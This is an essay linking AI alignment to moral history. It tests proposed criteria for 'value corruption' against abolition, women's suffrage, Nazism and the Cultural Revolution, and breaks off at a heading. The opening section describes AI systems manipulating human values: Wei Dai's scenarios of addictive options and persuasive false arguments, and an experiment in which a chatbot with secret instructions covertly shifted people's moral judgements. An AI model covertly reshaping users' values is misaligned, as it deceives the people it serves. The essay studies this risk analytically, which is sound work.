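# Historical moral changes as tests of criteria for value corruption

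## What is value corruption, and why test its criteria on history?

Value corruption is a change that damages or distorts a person's values, rather than improving or legitimately revising them. Writers on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people want, use the term, but the problem is older than computers. A planter's son in eighteenth-century England might grow up thinking slavery natural and come to find it monstrous. A German schoolteacher in the 1930s who used to treat all her pupils alike might come to believe that the Jewish children are a danger to the nation. Most people today would say that his values improved and hers were corrupted. Yet both might say that they learned something false when they were young and have now seen through it.

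A criterion, or test, of value corruption is a rule that labels a change of values as corrupt or legitimate based on stated features of the change, such as who approves of it, how it came about or who gained by it. It is hard to find a rule that separates the planter's son from the schoolteacher for a better reason than that people now happen to like the values the son ended up with.

### Why AI alignment needs the distinction

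An AI system that aims to give people what they want can succeed by changing what they want. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) says that once a system's own operation forms people's preferences, satisfying those preferences "shapes people rather than serving them". Some shaping is harmless, and some is education, so banning all influence would not solve the problem.

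Wei Dai, a computer engineer, set out the worry in a December 2018 LessWrong post, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. Machine-learning systems can fail badly on inputs unlike those they learned from (distributional shift), and people can craft inputs that fool them (adversarial examples). Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. People form their values in a narrow range of situations, and outside that range their judgements may be little better than random.

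So even an AI system built to help could do damage. It could give people so much power so fast, or put them in circumstances so strange, that their moral development falls behind and their values stop applying or give more or less random answers. It could create options that parts of the human motivational system cannot resist, with effects like video-game and social-media addiction but stronger. While working out what a person most wants, it could in effect be searching for inputs that make that person's judgement fail. It could also answer a user's moral question with an argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong. Dai granted that new technology would cause some of these problems without AI, but he expected AI to make them worse by speeding up such technologies faster than people learn to handle them.

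Deliberate corruption is a separate danger. In a world with many AI systems, some aligned with rival owners and some with no one, Dai expected a strong incentive to shift other people's values in profitable directions. Attacking is easier than defending because checking whether a target has accepted the new values is simple, so an attacking system can learn by trial what works. A defending system has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and Dai thought it unclear how anyone would teach it to. Blocking all outside messages would prevent this manipulation, but it would also cut people off from whatever they still had to learn. People who think their values are already complete can accept that loss, which puts more doubtful and open-minded people at a disadvantage.

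In the comments under the post, Dai suggested some human precedents. He wrote that people have a safeguard, because gut reaction and explicit reasoning check each other and a person feels confused when the two disagree. The safeguard can fail if both err in the same direction, or if one is so confident that it overrides the other. Dai thought it may be enough against human persuaders much of the time, but that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults could perhaps count as cases where other humans got past it. He mentioned these examples in brackets and did not develop them. They are still useful, because historians know a good deal about how people became Nazis, and nobody has a comparable record for superhuman persuasion.

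One commenter asked by what standard a person's values could be mistaken, since those values are the standard by which the person judges things. Dai admitted that he had no definitive answer. He relied on the intuition that some values are more arbitrary than others: a value that someone learned as a child, or can defend with deep philosophical reasons, seems less arbitrary than one that a cosmic ray knocked into the brain. This intuition is reasonable but of limited use for real conversions, because converts usually have reasons, and it is hard to say what makes some of those reasons bad.

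Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was less worried. In the discussion under Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he suggested that deliberate corruption was largely a matter of incentives, which policy work might change. He hoped that cautious overseers would guard against accidental corruption by making their concern clear to the system. Dai replied that a system in a fast-moving world would have to ask its overseers many questions, and that these questions might corrupt the overseers. Shah answered that the system could first help build a theory of value corruption and hold back the risky questions until the theory was ready. Dai's preferred remedies included an AI that can distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Shah and Dai disagreed about how urgent the work was, but Shah's proposed theory and Dai's proposed AI both need a criterion that nobody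 yet has.

Experiments have since provided evidence for part of this worry. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 volunteers, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral they found scenes such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Each volunteer then discussed four scenes with a chatbot that had secret instructions to lower high ratings and raise low ones, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. Among the 26 people whose results covered both directions, the average rating of the scenes they had judged mildly rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Among the 47 who came back for the follow-up, the average for scenes they had judged harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings barely changed after the neutral conversations.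 The volunteers found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers took as a sign that the pressure had gone unnoticed.

The sample is small and young. The chatbot also always pushed participants towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway on a second try, though the researchers report checks that rule out this explanation. Larger studies found similar effects in politics. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* describes a December 2025 paper in *Nature* in which a short exchange with a chatbot shifted voters' preferences on candidates and policies. A companion paper in *Science* found that the chatbots that offered the most facts were the most persuasive, and that the chatbots densest in information also made the most inaccurate claims. This is close to the danger Dai describes, an argument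 that is both wrong and persuasive.

But we can't tell from an effect size whether the chatbot in Hong Kong corrupted anyone, because someone who came to judge nepotism more severely may have improved.

### Four families of tests

Most proposals for telling the two apart belong to one of four families.

Under an **endorsement test**, a change is legitimate if the person approves of it beforehand (prior endorsement), afterwards (later endorsement) or knowing the facts and how the change came about (informed endorsement). *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, uses a rule of this sort, exempting cases in which users reflect on a new view and feel that it authentically represents their values. The obvious worry is that fanatics may approve of their own fanaticism. Althaus suggests in *David Althaus's Shortform* that ideological fanaticism may persist even after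 a long period of reflection.

Under a **process test**, a change is legitimate if it came about in the right way, whatever values it produced. Open argument usually counts in a change's favour and coercion against it, but proposals differ on what matters most. The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann, for example, gives the most importance to self-determination. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) examines a stronger claim, that a good method of moral inquiry can itself constitute progress as well as lead to it.

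Under a **self-interest test**, a change is suspect if the new values favour the interests or power of those who adopt them. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell discuss the edict of 212, in which the Emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to all free men living under Roman rule. Some historians think he may have wanted to quell unrest, raise more tax or find more soldiers. If so, Buchanan and Powell would call the edict an improvement but hesitate to call it moral progress without qualification.

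Under a **realist test**, a change is legitimate if it moves towards moral truth or happens because of it. The test presupposes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.

### How to score a test

A test is scored against the modern verdict on a historical change, which is the judgement that most people would now give of it. The scorer first applies the test without looking at that verdict. Nobody can forget how Nazism ended, so in practice this means fixing the rule before turning to the case and using only the facts that the rule mentions. The scorer then compares the test's result with the modern verdict. A misfire is either a false alarm, in which the test labels as corrupt a change that the modern verdict approves, or a miss, in which it passes as legitimate a change that the modern verdict condemns.

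In an invented example, a farmer named Karel believes that girls need no schooling past twelve. He falls ill and spends six weeks in a distant hospital, where the man in the next bed, a retired teacher, argues with him every evening. Karel goes home convinced that his daughter has as much right to an education as his son, and he sells a field to pay for it. Ten years later he is glad he did. Most people today would approve of the change, so its label is "legitimate".

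On the day he entered the hospital, Karel would have been appalled by the belief he was about to adopt, so a prior endorsement test wrongly classifies his change as corrupt. A later endorsement test correctly classifies it as not corrupt. A process test could go either way, depending on which facts it counts. Karel could answer back every evening, but he was also weak, far from his family and exposed to one persistent voice. A self-interest test does not classify the change as corrupt, because he lost a field by it. A realist test gives no result until somebody supplies the moral truth about girls' schooling, and if testers supply their own opinion, the test will trivially agree with the verdict.

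In the reverse case, Karel starts out paying for his daughter's schooling, then spends six weeks at a sect's retreat, comes home and takes her out of school. Ten years later he is still grateful to the sect. The change is now labelled "corrupt", so the later endorsement test is wrong to pass him. The prior endorsement test correctly flags him, but this is weak evidence for the test, since it flags nearly everyone who ends up with values they would earlier have hated.

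For this reason a fair score has to count both misses and false alarms. A rule that labels every change corrupt never produces a miss, and a rule that passes every change never produces a false alarm. On two approved and two condemned cases, either of these useless rules gets two out of four right, the same as the average from flipping a coin for each case. Coin flips have a one in sixteen chance of getting all four right. If a dozen people each flip a coin for all four cases, the odds are slightly better than even that at least one of them will get a perfect score, so someone who tries enough versions of a test will probably get one by luck. With so few cases, knowing why a test got a case wrong is more useful than knowing its score.

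The two errors would also do different harm. An AI system whose test often raised false alarms might have shielded slaveholders from abolitionists' arguments, while one whose test often missed corruption might have let a Nazi recruiter's arguments reach people.

A rule can fit every case and still be useless. For example, "A change is corrupt if it leads people to do terrible things" always fits because whoever applies it must already know which things are terrible, so it restates the verdict without explaining it. It would not help with changes happening now, which have no settled verdict and are the ones an AI system would have to judge.

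### Why history

Whoever invents a case like Karel's can choose facts that make a favoured test come out well. Nobody arranged the facts of historical changes to suit a test. We also know how those changes turned out, and the stakes were real, because people risked their lives or killed for the new values.

Philosophers who study moral progress already work in a similar way. Buchanan and Powell begin with changes that look like clear improvements, among them the decline of slavery, the spread of political rights to all adult citizens and the growing recognition of women's equal rights. They sort these changes into types and count it against a theory if it cannot accommodate them all. *Knowledge Versus Understanding* treats women's right to vote and the condemnation of slavery as indisputable examples of moral progress. According to *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021), several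 authors start from agreed cases like these, although critics object that this takes the status quo for granted.

Testing criteria for corruption requires historical changes for the worse as well as improvements. If every case were an improvement, a criterion that never identified corruption would get a perfect score. So alongside the turn against slavery and the extension of the vote to women, the cases should include conversion to Nazism and the zeal of China's Cultural Revolution. In both of these, large numbers of people sincerely adopted new values, and most people now look back on the result with horror.

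Alignment researchers have also turned to history, with a different aim. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 18 language models on texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century, two for each century, to stand in for the people of those times. They hope AI systems can learn how moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, works and so avoid making today's moral mistakes permanent. In one of their benchmarks, an AI system sees the values of successive centuries and scores higher the closer it comes to the values of later ones. This is a reasonable way to reward foresight, but it assumes that later values are better, which a test of value corruption has to leave open. Each step in the benchmark also spans a whole century, and more than 99 per cent of the documents are in English, so twelve years of Nazi rule in Germany and a decade of upheaval in China would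 hardly show up in it.

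## What changed in the four cases, and what do most people think of them now?

Testing a criterion against history requires knowing who changed their minds and about what. This is easy to get wrong because the best records are of laws, and a law can change while many people's values stay the same. A Jamaican planter who released his workers on the date Parliament set may still have thought that Parliament was robbing him. A German clerk who gave the Hitler salute in 1934 may have meant it, or may have feared that a colleague would report him if he didn't.

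It helps to distinguish what the law allowed, what people did and what they thought was right. The evidence is strongest for the law, weaker for behavior and weakest for beliefs. Modern opinion polling began only in the 1930s, so for most of these changes the only evidence of people's values is what they did, such as signing petitions, voting or keeping diaries.

### Britain turns against slavery

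*Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) reports that British ships carried more than half of the people slave traders transported between 1791 and 1805. Organised opposition started with the Quakers, a small Protestant group. They had already begun to expel members involved in the slave trade when they petitioned Parliament against it in 1783. A national campaign followed in 1787, when twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a society to abolish the trade.

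The campaign relied mainly on petitions. In 1788 about 11,000 people in Manchester, a fifth of the town, signed one. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions, 185 of them from Scotland, according to the National Library of Scotland. *Popular Politics and British Anti-Slavery* (Oldfield, 1998) puts that year's signatures at 400,000. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) counts more than 750,000 in 1814, collected in just over a month. The total for 1833 was nearly 1.25 million. The Anti-Slavery Society had agreed in 1830 to let women sign, and almost 300,000 of those who signed in 1833 were women, according to Gloucestershire County Council.

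Writers' descriptions of the same numbers seem to conflict. Anthis and Anthis say one Briton in sixteen signed in 1814, while Figueroa and Fouka write at one point that a fifth of adults signed in 1814 and again in 1833. Elsewhere in their paper, they write that a fifth of men over 15 signed in 1833. That version fits better, because about 950,000 men signed that year and Britain had a little under five million men over 15. This is still a remarkable share for a country with no mass parties and few voters.

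A signature is weak evidence of conviction, though. In July 1833 a writer in the *Monthly Repository* (archived online at NCSE) calculated that the anti-slavery petitions averaged only 263 names each, close to the size of a dissenting congregation. The writer detested slavery but suspected "a kind of petition-manufacturing machinery" run by the Anti-Slavery Society and the chapels. Huzzey and Miller (2020), in *Petitions, Parliament and Political Culture*, add that people might sign out of social obligation, and that parliamentary clerks seldom recorded signatures before 1833, so the earlier totals are rougher.

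The petitions also asked for different things. The 1792 petitions opposed the British slave trade, and the 1833 petitions opposed slavery in the colonies. The 1814 petitions opposed a treaty that let France resume its own slave trade. Huzzey points out in *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning* that even Caribbean slave-owners could support the 1814 demand, so the figure for that year is weak evidence of how many Britons wanted to free enslaved people.

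The law changed in steps. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* credits the ban more to supporters at Westminster than to mass support. About 700,000 people remained enslaved in the British West Indies (Baker 2024, *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*). Abolitionists had hoped that slavery would fade once the supply of captives stopped. When slavery persisted, they regrouped in 1823 to campaign for gradual emancipation, and by 1831 a younger faction wanted immediate emancipation. That winter, around 60,000 enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica, and reports of how brutally the authorities suppressed the revolt strengthened the case for acting quickly.

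In the preamble to the *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833* (Irish Statute Book), Parliament declared it "just and expedient" to free the slaves and promised their owners reasonable compensation. The owners got £20 million, about 40 per cent of that year's government spending, and the people they had enslaved got nothing. Only children under six were freed immediately. Everyone older had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", without pay, according to Baker, until Parliament ended the scheme in August 1838.

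Behaviour changed more slowly than the law. The fines in the 1807 Act did not deter British slave traders, so in 1811 Parliament made slave trading a felony. In 1823 the Commons resolved that enslaved people should be treated less harshly, including limits on whipping, but it left enforcement to the colonial legislatures, and little changed.

Owning people went from being seen as a respectable investment to being seen as a wrong. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the cause in the Commons after William Wilberforce, said in 1823 that slave-owners were "more unfortunate than culpable", because people had thought their investment moral when they made it. This change did not lead most abolitionists to believe in racial equality. Wilberforce once chaired a dinner for the African and Asiatic Society at which the African and Asian guests ate at the far end of the table, behind a screen. He also opposed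 giving more people the vote. A test therefore has to judge the belief that nobody may own another person separately from the rest of the abolitionists' outlook.

### Women gain the vote

In September 1893, New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections. Campaigners had collected nearly 32,000 signatures that year, and the bill passed the upper house by 20 votes to 18. Women could not stand for parliament until 1919.

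In 1918, Britain gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property qualification, about 8.4 million people. In 1928, it gave women the vote on the same terms as men. In the United States, Wyoming Territory let women vote in 1869, and in August 1920 the Nineteenth Amendment barred every state from denying the vote on grounds of sex. Southern states still kept most Black women from voting, as they did Black men, until the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

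Switzerland adopted women's suffrage much later, and it offers the best evidence of what ordinary men thought, because they voted on it. Support rose from 33 per cent in February 1959 to 66 per cent in February 1971. Deaths and new voters replace perhaps a quarter of an adult electorate over twelve years. Even if every man who died had voted no and every newcomer voted yes, support would have reached only about 58 per cent. Unless very different men turned out the second time, many must have changed their minds, or at least their votes.

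In the small canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, by contrast, the law changed even though most of the men, as far as anyone can tell, did not change their minds. They refused again in April 1990 to let women vote in cantonal affairs, and the federal court overruled them that November.

Something similar happened on a larger scale in the United States. In 1937, seventeen years after the Nineteenth Amendment, Gallup asked Americans whether they would vote for a woman for president if she were qualified in every other respect. Only about a third said they would. Many people seem to have accepted women as voters long before they accepted them as leaders. The change being scored here is their acceptance as voters.

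### Germany turns to Nazism

The National Socialist party never won a majority in a free national election. It was a fringe group for most of the 1920s, and in May 1928 it won about 800,000 votes, or 2.6 per cent. After the Depression began, its share rose to 18 per cent in September 1930 and 37 per cent in July 1932, when 13.7 million people voted for it, then fell to 33 per cent that November. President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. In March the party won 44 per cent in an election held while its stormtroopers beat up opponents and the police arrested Communists.

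After that, the numbers rise fast but are weaker evidence of support. Party membership roughly tripled within months of Hitler's appointment. The Hitler Youth grew from around 100,000 members at the end of 1932 to more than five million at the end of 1936, by which time the government had banned or absorbed most rival youth groups. In 1935 the Nuremberg Laws stripped Jews of citizenship and forbade them to marry other Germans. By 1945 the regime and its helpers had murdered about six million Jews, along with millions of other people.

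The number of Germans who came to hold Nazi values is much harder to establish than the number who voted for the party or joined it. Someone who voted for it in 1932, when about six million Germans were out of work, may have wanted a job or revenge for the Versailles treaty and given little thought to Jews. Someone who joined in April 1933 may have wanted to keep a civil service post. After 1933 nobody could safely give a pollster an honest answer. The historical record leaves no doubt that there were many sincere converts, but any exact figure would be a guess. The tests are about those converts, such as a schoolteacher who came to believe that her Jewish pupils were a danger, and not about people who saluted out of fear.

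### China's Cultural Revolution

The Cultural Revolution began with a Communist Party notification of 16 May 1966. Education About Asia's *From Red Guards to Thinking Individuals* describes it as essentially a purge of Liu Shaoqi and his supporters by his rival Mao Zedong, China's ruler, who presented it as a war on bourgeois ideas. On 29 May, students from senior officials' families at a Beijing middle school formed a Red Guard organisation to rebel against their teachers. On 1 August Mao wrote to them that they were right to rebel, and Red Guard groups spread across the country. By late November he had appeared before twelve million Red Guards in Tiananmen Square. Mao relied on a letter and a few rallies, with hardly any legislation, whereas the change in the British case was made by an Act of Parliament.

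The Red Guards in middle and high schools were between 13 and 18, the first generation born under Communist rule. The sociologist Anita Chan argues that their schooling had already taught them to worship Mao and to sacrifice themselves for the public good. Their views of who was an enemy, and of what they were entitled to do to enemies, seem to have changed in 1966. Officials had sorted families into "red" classes, such as workers, soldiers and party cadres, and "black" ones, such as former landlords and rightists, and had urged children of the black classes to break with their parents. Now students searched people's houses, burned books, smashed temples and beat their teachers.

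On 5 August 1966, girls at an elite Beijing school tortured their vice-principal, Bian Zhongyun, to death. She was 50 and had been a Communist since 1941. Party officials who heard of it did nothing. ChinaFile's *China’s Brave Underground Journal—II* puts the number of people killed in Beijing that month at 1,772, with Bian usually counted as the first. Yang (2016), in *The Red Guard Generation and Political Activism in China*, argues that violence became a way for young people to prove themselves as revolutionaries, and the generation soon split into factions that fought each other.

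The national death toll is uncertain. In *The Cultural Revolution in the Countryside* (2003), Andrew Walder and Yang Su used published county histories to estimate that between 750,000 and 1.5 million people died in rural China. In *Rebellion and Repression in China* (2014), Walder put the deaths between 1966 and 1971 at 1.1 to 1.6 million. Some other writers give much higher totals. Walder concluded that the authorities caused most of these deaths as they suppressed the rebels and restored order. The death toll is a poor measure of how many young people became zealots, because many of the killers were soldiers, militiamen and officials doing what their superiors wanted.

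From early 1967 Mao used the army to regain control, and in December 1968 he ordered urban students to the countryside. Sixteen million went between 1967 and 1980, nearly two million of them from the same school years as the Red Guards. Many lost their faith there. The rural poverty they saw did not match what the party had told them. Then in 1971 Mao's chosen successor, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash while trying to flee, and the party accused him of plotting a coup. So the values of many Red Guards changed twice within about ten years, as they became zealous and then disillusioned. Some historians date the end of the Cultural Revolution to April 1969, when a party congress confirmed the new leadership. The Chinese government and many scholars date it to 1976, after Mao's death.

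### Five groups of people

People within a country such as Britain or Germany changed their values at different times and for different reasons, so a test may work for some of them and fail for others. The table divides each case into five groups. Activists pushed for the change early, and late joiners came to support it once it was winning. Children grew up with the new values and may never have held the old ones. Beneficiaries gained from the change, whether or not they had asked for it. The overruled opposed or obstructed the change and lost.

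| | Slavery | Votes for women | Nazism | Cultural Revolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Activists** | Quakers, petition organisers | Suffrage societies | Party members of the 1920s | The first Red Guards |
| **Late joiners** | MPs who switched sides by 1807 | Swiss men who switched after 1959 | People who joined after January 1933 | Students from "problem" families; factory and office workers |
| **Children** | Britons who grew up after 1833 | People who grew up with women voting | Hitler Youth members | Most Red Guards |
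| **Beneficiaries** | Enslaved people; owners, through compensation | Women | People who got the jobs and property of Jews | Mao's allies; rebels who took over offices |
| **Overruled** | Planters and their supporters | Men and women who opposed the vote | Jews, Social Democrats, Communists | Teachers, purged officials, "black" families |

Some people belong in more than one category. Most Red Guards were both activists and children. Slave-owners lost the argument over abolition and received compensation, though the papers in The National Archives' *The 1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims* include complaints from some of them about how the payments worked.

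The motives of late joiners are the hardest to judge, because ambition, fear and sincere conversion can all look the same from outside. Anthis and Anthis write that some pro-slavery MPs switched to supporting abolition in 1807 because they could see it was coming and did not want to be left behind. According to Baker, more than 200 successful candidates in the 1832 election had pledged themselves to immediate abolition, which the public strongly favoured at the time. H. H. Asquith, who resisted votes for women as British prime minister, announced in 1917 that he now supported them, citing women's work in the war. In China, students from families with a doubtful class label insisted that they too had a right to rebel, and some attacked their own parents.

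The overruled are a mixed group as well. Dumas (2012) describes Britons who defended slavery in Parliament, published propaganda for it and organised petitions. Not all of slavery's defenders were rich. Drescher's *The Breakthrough 1787–92* cites a 1792 letter in which the mayor of Liverpool, a slaving port, reported that journeymen carpenters were talking of pulling down abolitionists' houses if the trade ended. Opponents of women's suffrage included many women, and a British league of them gathered more than 300,000 signatures against it before the First World War. In Germany and China, the overruled included people who had never opposed anything and were targeted for their ancestry or their job. A Jewish shopkeeper is grouped with a sugar planter here, though it may seem wrong, because someone who applies a test without looking at the verdict can't yet take into account which of them deserved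 to lose.

### The modern verdict

Almost everyone now thinks slavery is wrong. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights prohibited it in all its forms in 1948, and in 1981 Mauritania became the last country to abolish it by law. Pollsters hardly ever ask whether slavery was wrong, presumably because they know what people would answer. People still argue about reparations and statues, but hardly anyone in those arguments defends slavery. Even so, the International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 50 million people were living in modern slavery in 2021, including 22 million in forced marriages.

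Votes for women are almost as widely accepted. In surveys of 34 countries that the Pew Research Center reported in 2020, a median of 94 per cent of people thought it important that women have the same rights as men, and 74 per cent thought it very important. The question was about rights in general, so the answers are only indirect evidence of what people think about the vote. But nearly every country that holds elections lets women vote in them, and Saudi Arabia, one of the last to exclude women, let them vote in municipal elections in 2015. The remaining dissent is mostly about other issues, such as political leadership. In 2023 the United Nations Development Programme, which analysed surveys covering 85 per cent of the world's population, reported that about half of people think men make better political leaders. Some people in a few places still openly oppose women voting, including some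 conservative American pastors who would give each household one vote, cast by the husband.

A large majority of Germans condemn Nazism, though a smaller one than outsiders might expect. In a 2007 poll for the magazine *Stern*, Forsa asked whether National Socialism had also had good sides, such as building motorways or supporting families. A quarter said yes and 70 per cent said no, with people over 60 the most likely to say yes. The quarter overstates how many Germans don't condemn Nazism, because people can accept that the regime built roads without approving of it.

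The MEMO survey for the German foundation EVZ found in 2025 that 38 per cent wanted to draw a line under the Nazi past and 37 per cent did not. That question is about remembrance, and someone can be tired of hearing about a crime and still think it was a crime. German law punishes public approval of Nazi rule in some circumstances, so public silence is poor evidence of what people think, but survey answers are anonymous. Germans also took time to condemn Nazism, and in the first years after the war many still called it a good idea badly carried out.

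The verdict on the Cultural Revolution is the least secure of the four, because most of the evidence comes from the party that carried it out. In June 1981 the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party adopted a resolution on the party's history since 1949. The Committee held the Cultural Revolution responsible for the heaviest losses that the party, state and people had suffered in that time. It said Mao had started and led the Cultural Revolution on the basis of a mistaken theory of class struggle, and it blamed Lin Biao and the group around Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, for exploiting his errors. But it also said that Mao's contributions came first and his mistakes second. The leaders behind the resolution were not neutral. Deng Xiaoping, who oversaw the drafting, had been purged twice during the Cultural Revolution. Still, the party has kept to this judgement, and in a 2021 resolution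 on its history it again called the Cultural Revolution a disaster.

The views of ordinary Chinese people are harder to find out. In 2013 the state-run *Global Times* published a survey of about a thousand city residents in which 85 per cent said that Mao's merits outweighed his faults. That fits the party line and doesn't show what they thought of the Red Guards. A few former Red Guards have apologised in public, and according to ChinaFile the response included so much anger and sympathy that censors shut the discussion down. Yang finds that people's memories of the period still divide along the factional lines of fifty years ago.

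Some dissent is about the movement's aims. Former Red Guards quoted by Education About Asia explain their enthusiasm as anger at a privileged class of officials, and some hold that the conflict with this class was real. A person can believe that and still be horrified by what happened to Bian Zhongyun. It is much safer to apply the label "corrupt" to the belief that students were entitled to torment people like her than to the students' resentment of party privilege.

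## Does it help to ask whether people endorse their own change of values?

Endorsement tests use the simplest way to find out whether a change of values damaged someone, which is to ask her. Her answer decides the matter, so no outsider has to judge what she ought to care about. That answer may depend on when someone asks and how much she knows, so the test has prior, later and informed versions.

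John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", would have given different answers at different ages if asked whether he endorsed his change of values. He captained slave ships before he became a priest. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was deeply religious at the time and had no scruples about buying, torturing and killing people. He looked back on this with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. His pamphlet against it came out in 1788, 34 years after his last voyage as a captain. By then he was ashamed of what he had done, but as a young captain he would presumably have scorned the pamphlet's opinions.

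Newton's case also suggests that facts may not be enough. As a captain he knew more about what happened below deck than almost anyone who signed a petition in 1788, and for years the knowledge didn't trouble him.

### Asking beforehand

A prior endorsement test, which depends on whether a person's earlier self would have approved of the change, wrongly classifies Newton's change as corrupt, as it did the farmer Karel's. Many of the British petitioners had probably never thought much about slavery, so their earlier selves might have been indifferent, but a slaveholder who later changed his mind would have disapproved of the change beforehand.

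In Massachusetts, opponents of votes for women used prior endorsement as a political argument. In 1895 the legislature put a non-binding question on the November ballot, asking whether it was "expedient" to let women vote in municipal elections. Women could vote on the question because they had been able to vote for school committees since 1879. Ballotpedia's *1895 ballot measures* gives the result as 109,174 votes in favour and 187,837 against. Men voted against the proposal by 186,976 to 86,970, while women voted for it by 22,204 to 861.

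Hardly any women voted, though. The Lincoln Historical Society reports that about 7 per cent of those eligible registered and 4 per cent went to the polls. Women who opposed suffrage had urged others to stay away and declared beforehand that women's silence would mean "opposition or indifference". Both sides then claimed a victory of sorts, according to the Acton Historical Society's *Acton Women's 1895 Vote* (2016). Suffragists could say that 96 per cent of the women who voted wanted the vote, and their opponents could say that 96 per cent of women had not voted. Neither figure shows what most women thought, because a woman who opposed women's suffrage had to register as a voter to say so, although a few in nearby Concord did.

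The opponents of women's suffrage were organized and gave reasons for their view. The National Park Service's *Anti-Suffrage in Massachusetts* traces their movement to a committee of thirteen upper-class Boston women who began meeting in 1882. One opponent, Clara Leonard, wrote in 1884 that many of them believed "woman's power is greater without the ballot". They thought that women did more good through their families and charities, and that men already voted on their behalf. In 1895 they founded a formal association. The Massachusetts Historical Society's *Massachusetts Debates a Woman's Right to Vote* records its argument that "the great majority" of women did not want to vote. By 1915 the association had more than 35,000 members. A leaflet from the late 1890s, now in the Lewis Suffrage Collection, claims that women will not get the vote until most of them want it. Switzerland still had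 a women's federation against women's suffrage in 1971.

If we take these women at their word, we have to call the change corrupt in each of them who later came to accept voting. This is another false alarm, and it applies to many men too, since Massachusetts men voted two to one against women's suffrage in 1895 and again in 1915.

The prior version of the test correctly labels Nazism as corruption, at least for adult converts. Only about one voter in forty chose the Nazi Party in 1928. In *The Nazi Conscience*, the historian Claudia Koonz cites a comparison of five European countries in which Germans before 1933 were among the least antisemitic. A teacher who treated all her pupils alike in 1925 would probably have been appalled to learn what she would believe ten years later. But a child who joined the Hitler Youth at ten had few settled earlier values to consult.

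The Red Guards are harder to classify. If someone had asked them in 1965 whether they would approve of beating a teacher to death, most would surely have said no. But they had grown up worshipping Mao, and if asked whether they would approve of doing whatever he called on them to do, many might have said yes.

This is a problem for the obvious repair to the prior version, which is to ask people to approve in advance a way of changing instead of the values it leads to. When he was a captain, Newton might have agreed to follow the Bible wherever it led him, so the repaired test could pass his later change. But it could also pass the Red Guards' change, since they would have agreed to follow Mao.

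### Asking afterwards

Someone who has changed her values judges the change by her new values. If she is sincere, she will normally approve of it, and if she stops approving, she has probably begun to change again. Asking people after the change whether they endorse it therefore tends to measure whether the change lasted.

The endorsement test correctly passes John Newton, the slave trader who became an abolitionist. The planters who died believing that Parliament had robbed them don't count against abolition under this test, because their values never changed and they had no change to endorse. If the test required approval from everyone a change affected, Nazism would fail because Germany's Jews would have rejected it, but abolition would also fail because the planters rejected it. Whoever applies the test must therefore decide first whose approval matters.

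On women's suffrage, the later version probably gives the right answer too, though the evidence is thin. Many former opponents in Massachusetts registered once the Nineteenth Amendment passed. "I didn't believe in suffrage, but it's come," one of them said on election day in 1920. She said she was simply doing her political duty, as she had when she campaigned against the ballot. She had accepted the law, but it is unclear whether she had changed her mind.

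After the war, the Office of Military Government, United States (OMGUS) surveyed public opinion, including views of Nazism, in the American zone of Germany and the American and British sectors of Berlin. Between October 1945 and April 1947 it completed forty studies of the whole zone and 23 smaller or more local ones, with samples of 365 to 3,500 people and a total of more than 75,000. German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion (1945–47)* reports that in eleven surveys between November 1945 and December 1946, an average of 47 per cent of people thought National Socialism had been a good idea badly carried out, 41 per cent thought it a bad idea and 12 per cent had no opinion. The same archive's *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion (1945–48)* reports that the average for "a good idea" rose to 52 per cent in 1947.

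Individual surveys varied more than the averages suggest. The archive's *OMGUS Survey of Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism (1945–47)* shows 53 per cent in November 1945, 42 per cent the following July and 55 per cent in August 1947. In that last survey, the figure was 50 per cent in Bavaria, 64 per cent among Protestants and 68 per cent among people under 30. Those under 30 had been at most 15 when Hitler took power, so their high figure fits other evidence that Nazi schooling had lasting effects.

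These people had heard of the regime's crimes. About eight in ten said the Nuremberg trials were conducted justly, and about as many read the newspaper reports after the verdicts in the autumn of 1946. Yet the share who called National Socialism a good idea was higher the next year. Hunger may be part of the reason. In 1945, 17 per cent of people in the zone named food as their main worry, and by 1948 more than half did, so some may have been comparing the occupation with the years when they had enough to eat.

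The question also grouped very different views under one answer. Someone who missed full employment but thought the murder of the Jews a terrible crime could choose "a good idea badly carried out", and so could someone who was only sorry that Germany had lost. Some people may have hidden their loyalty from an army that was removing Nazis from their jobs. The interviewers spoke to people who had never been Nazis as well as to converts, and did not ask anyone to judge their own change of mind. Even so, it is hard to believe that most converts had disowned their Nazi values by 1947. For those who hadn't, the later version produces a miss.

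A tester could wait for a better answer, such as the one in the 2007 Forsa poll, where 70 per cent of Germans said National Socialism had no good sides. But most Germans alive in 2007 had been small children in 1945 or were born later, so the poll mostly measures what other people think of the converts. A tester who prefers the 2007 answers to those of 1947 also needs a reason other than agreeing with them.

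### Nazis with a clear conscience

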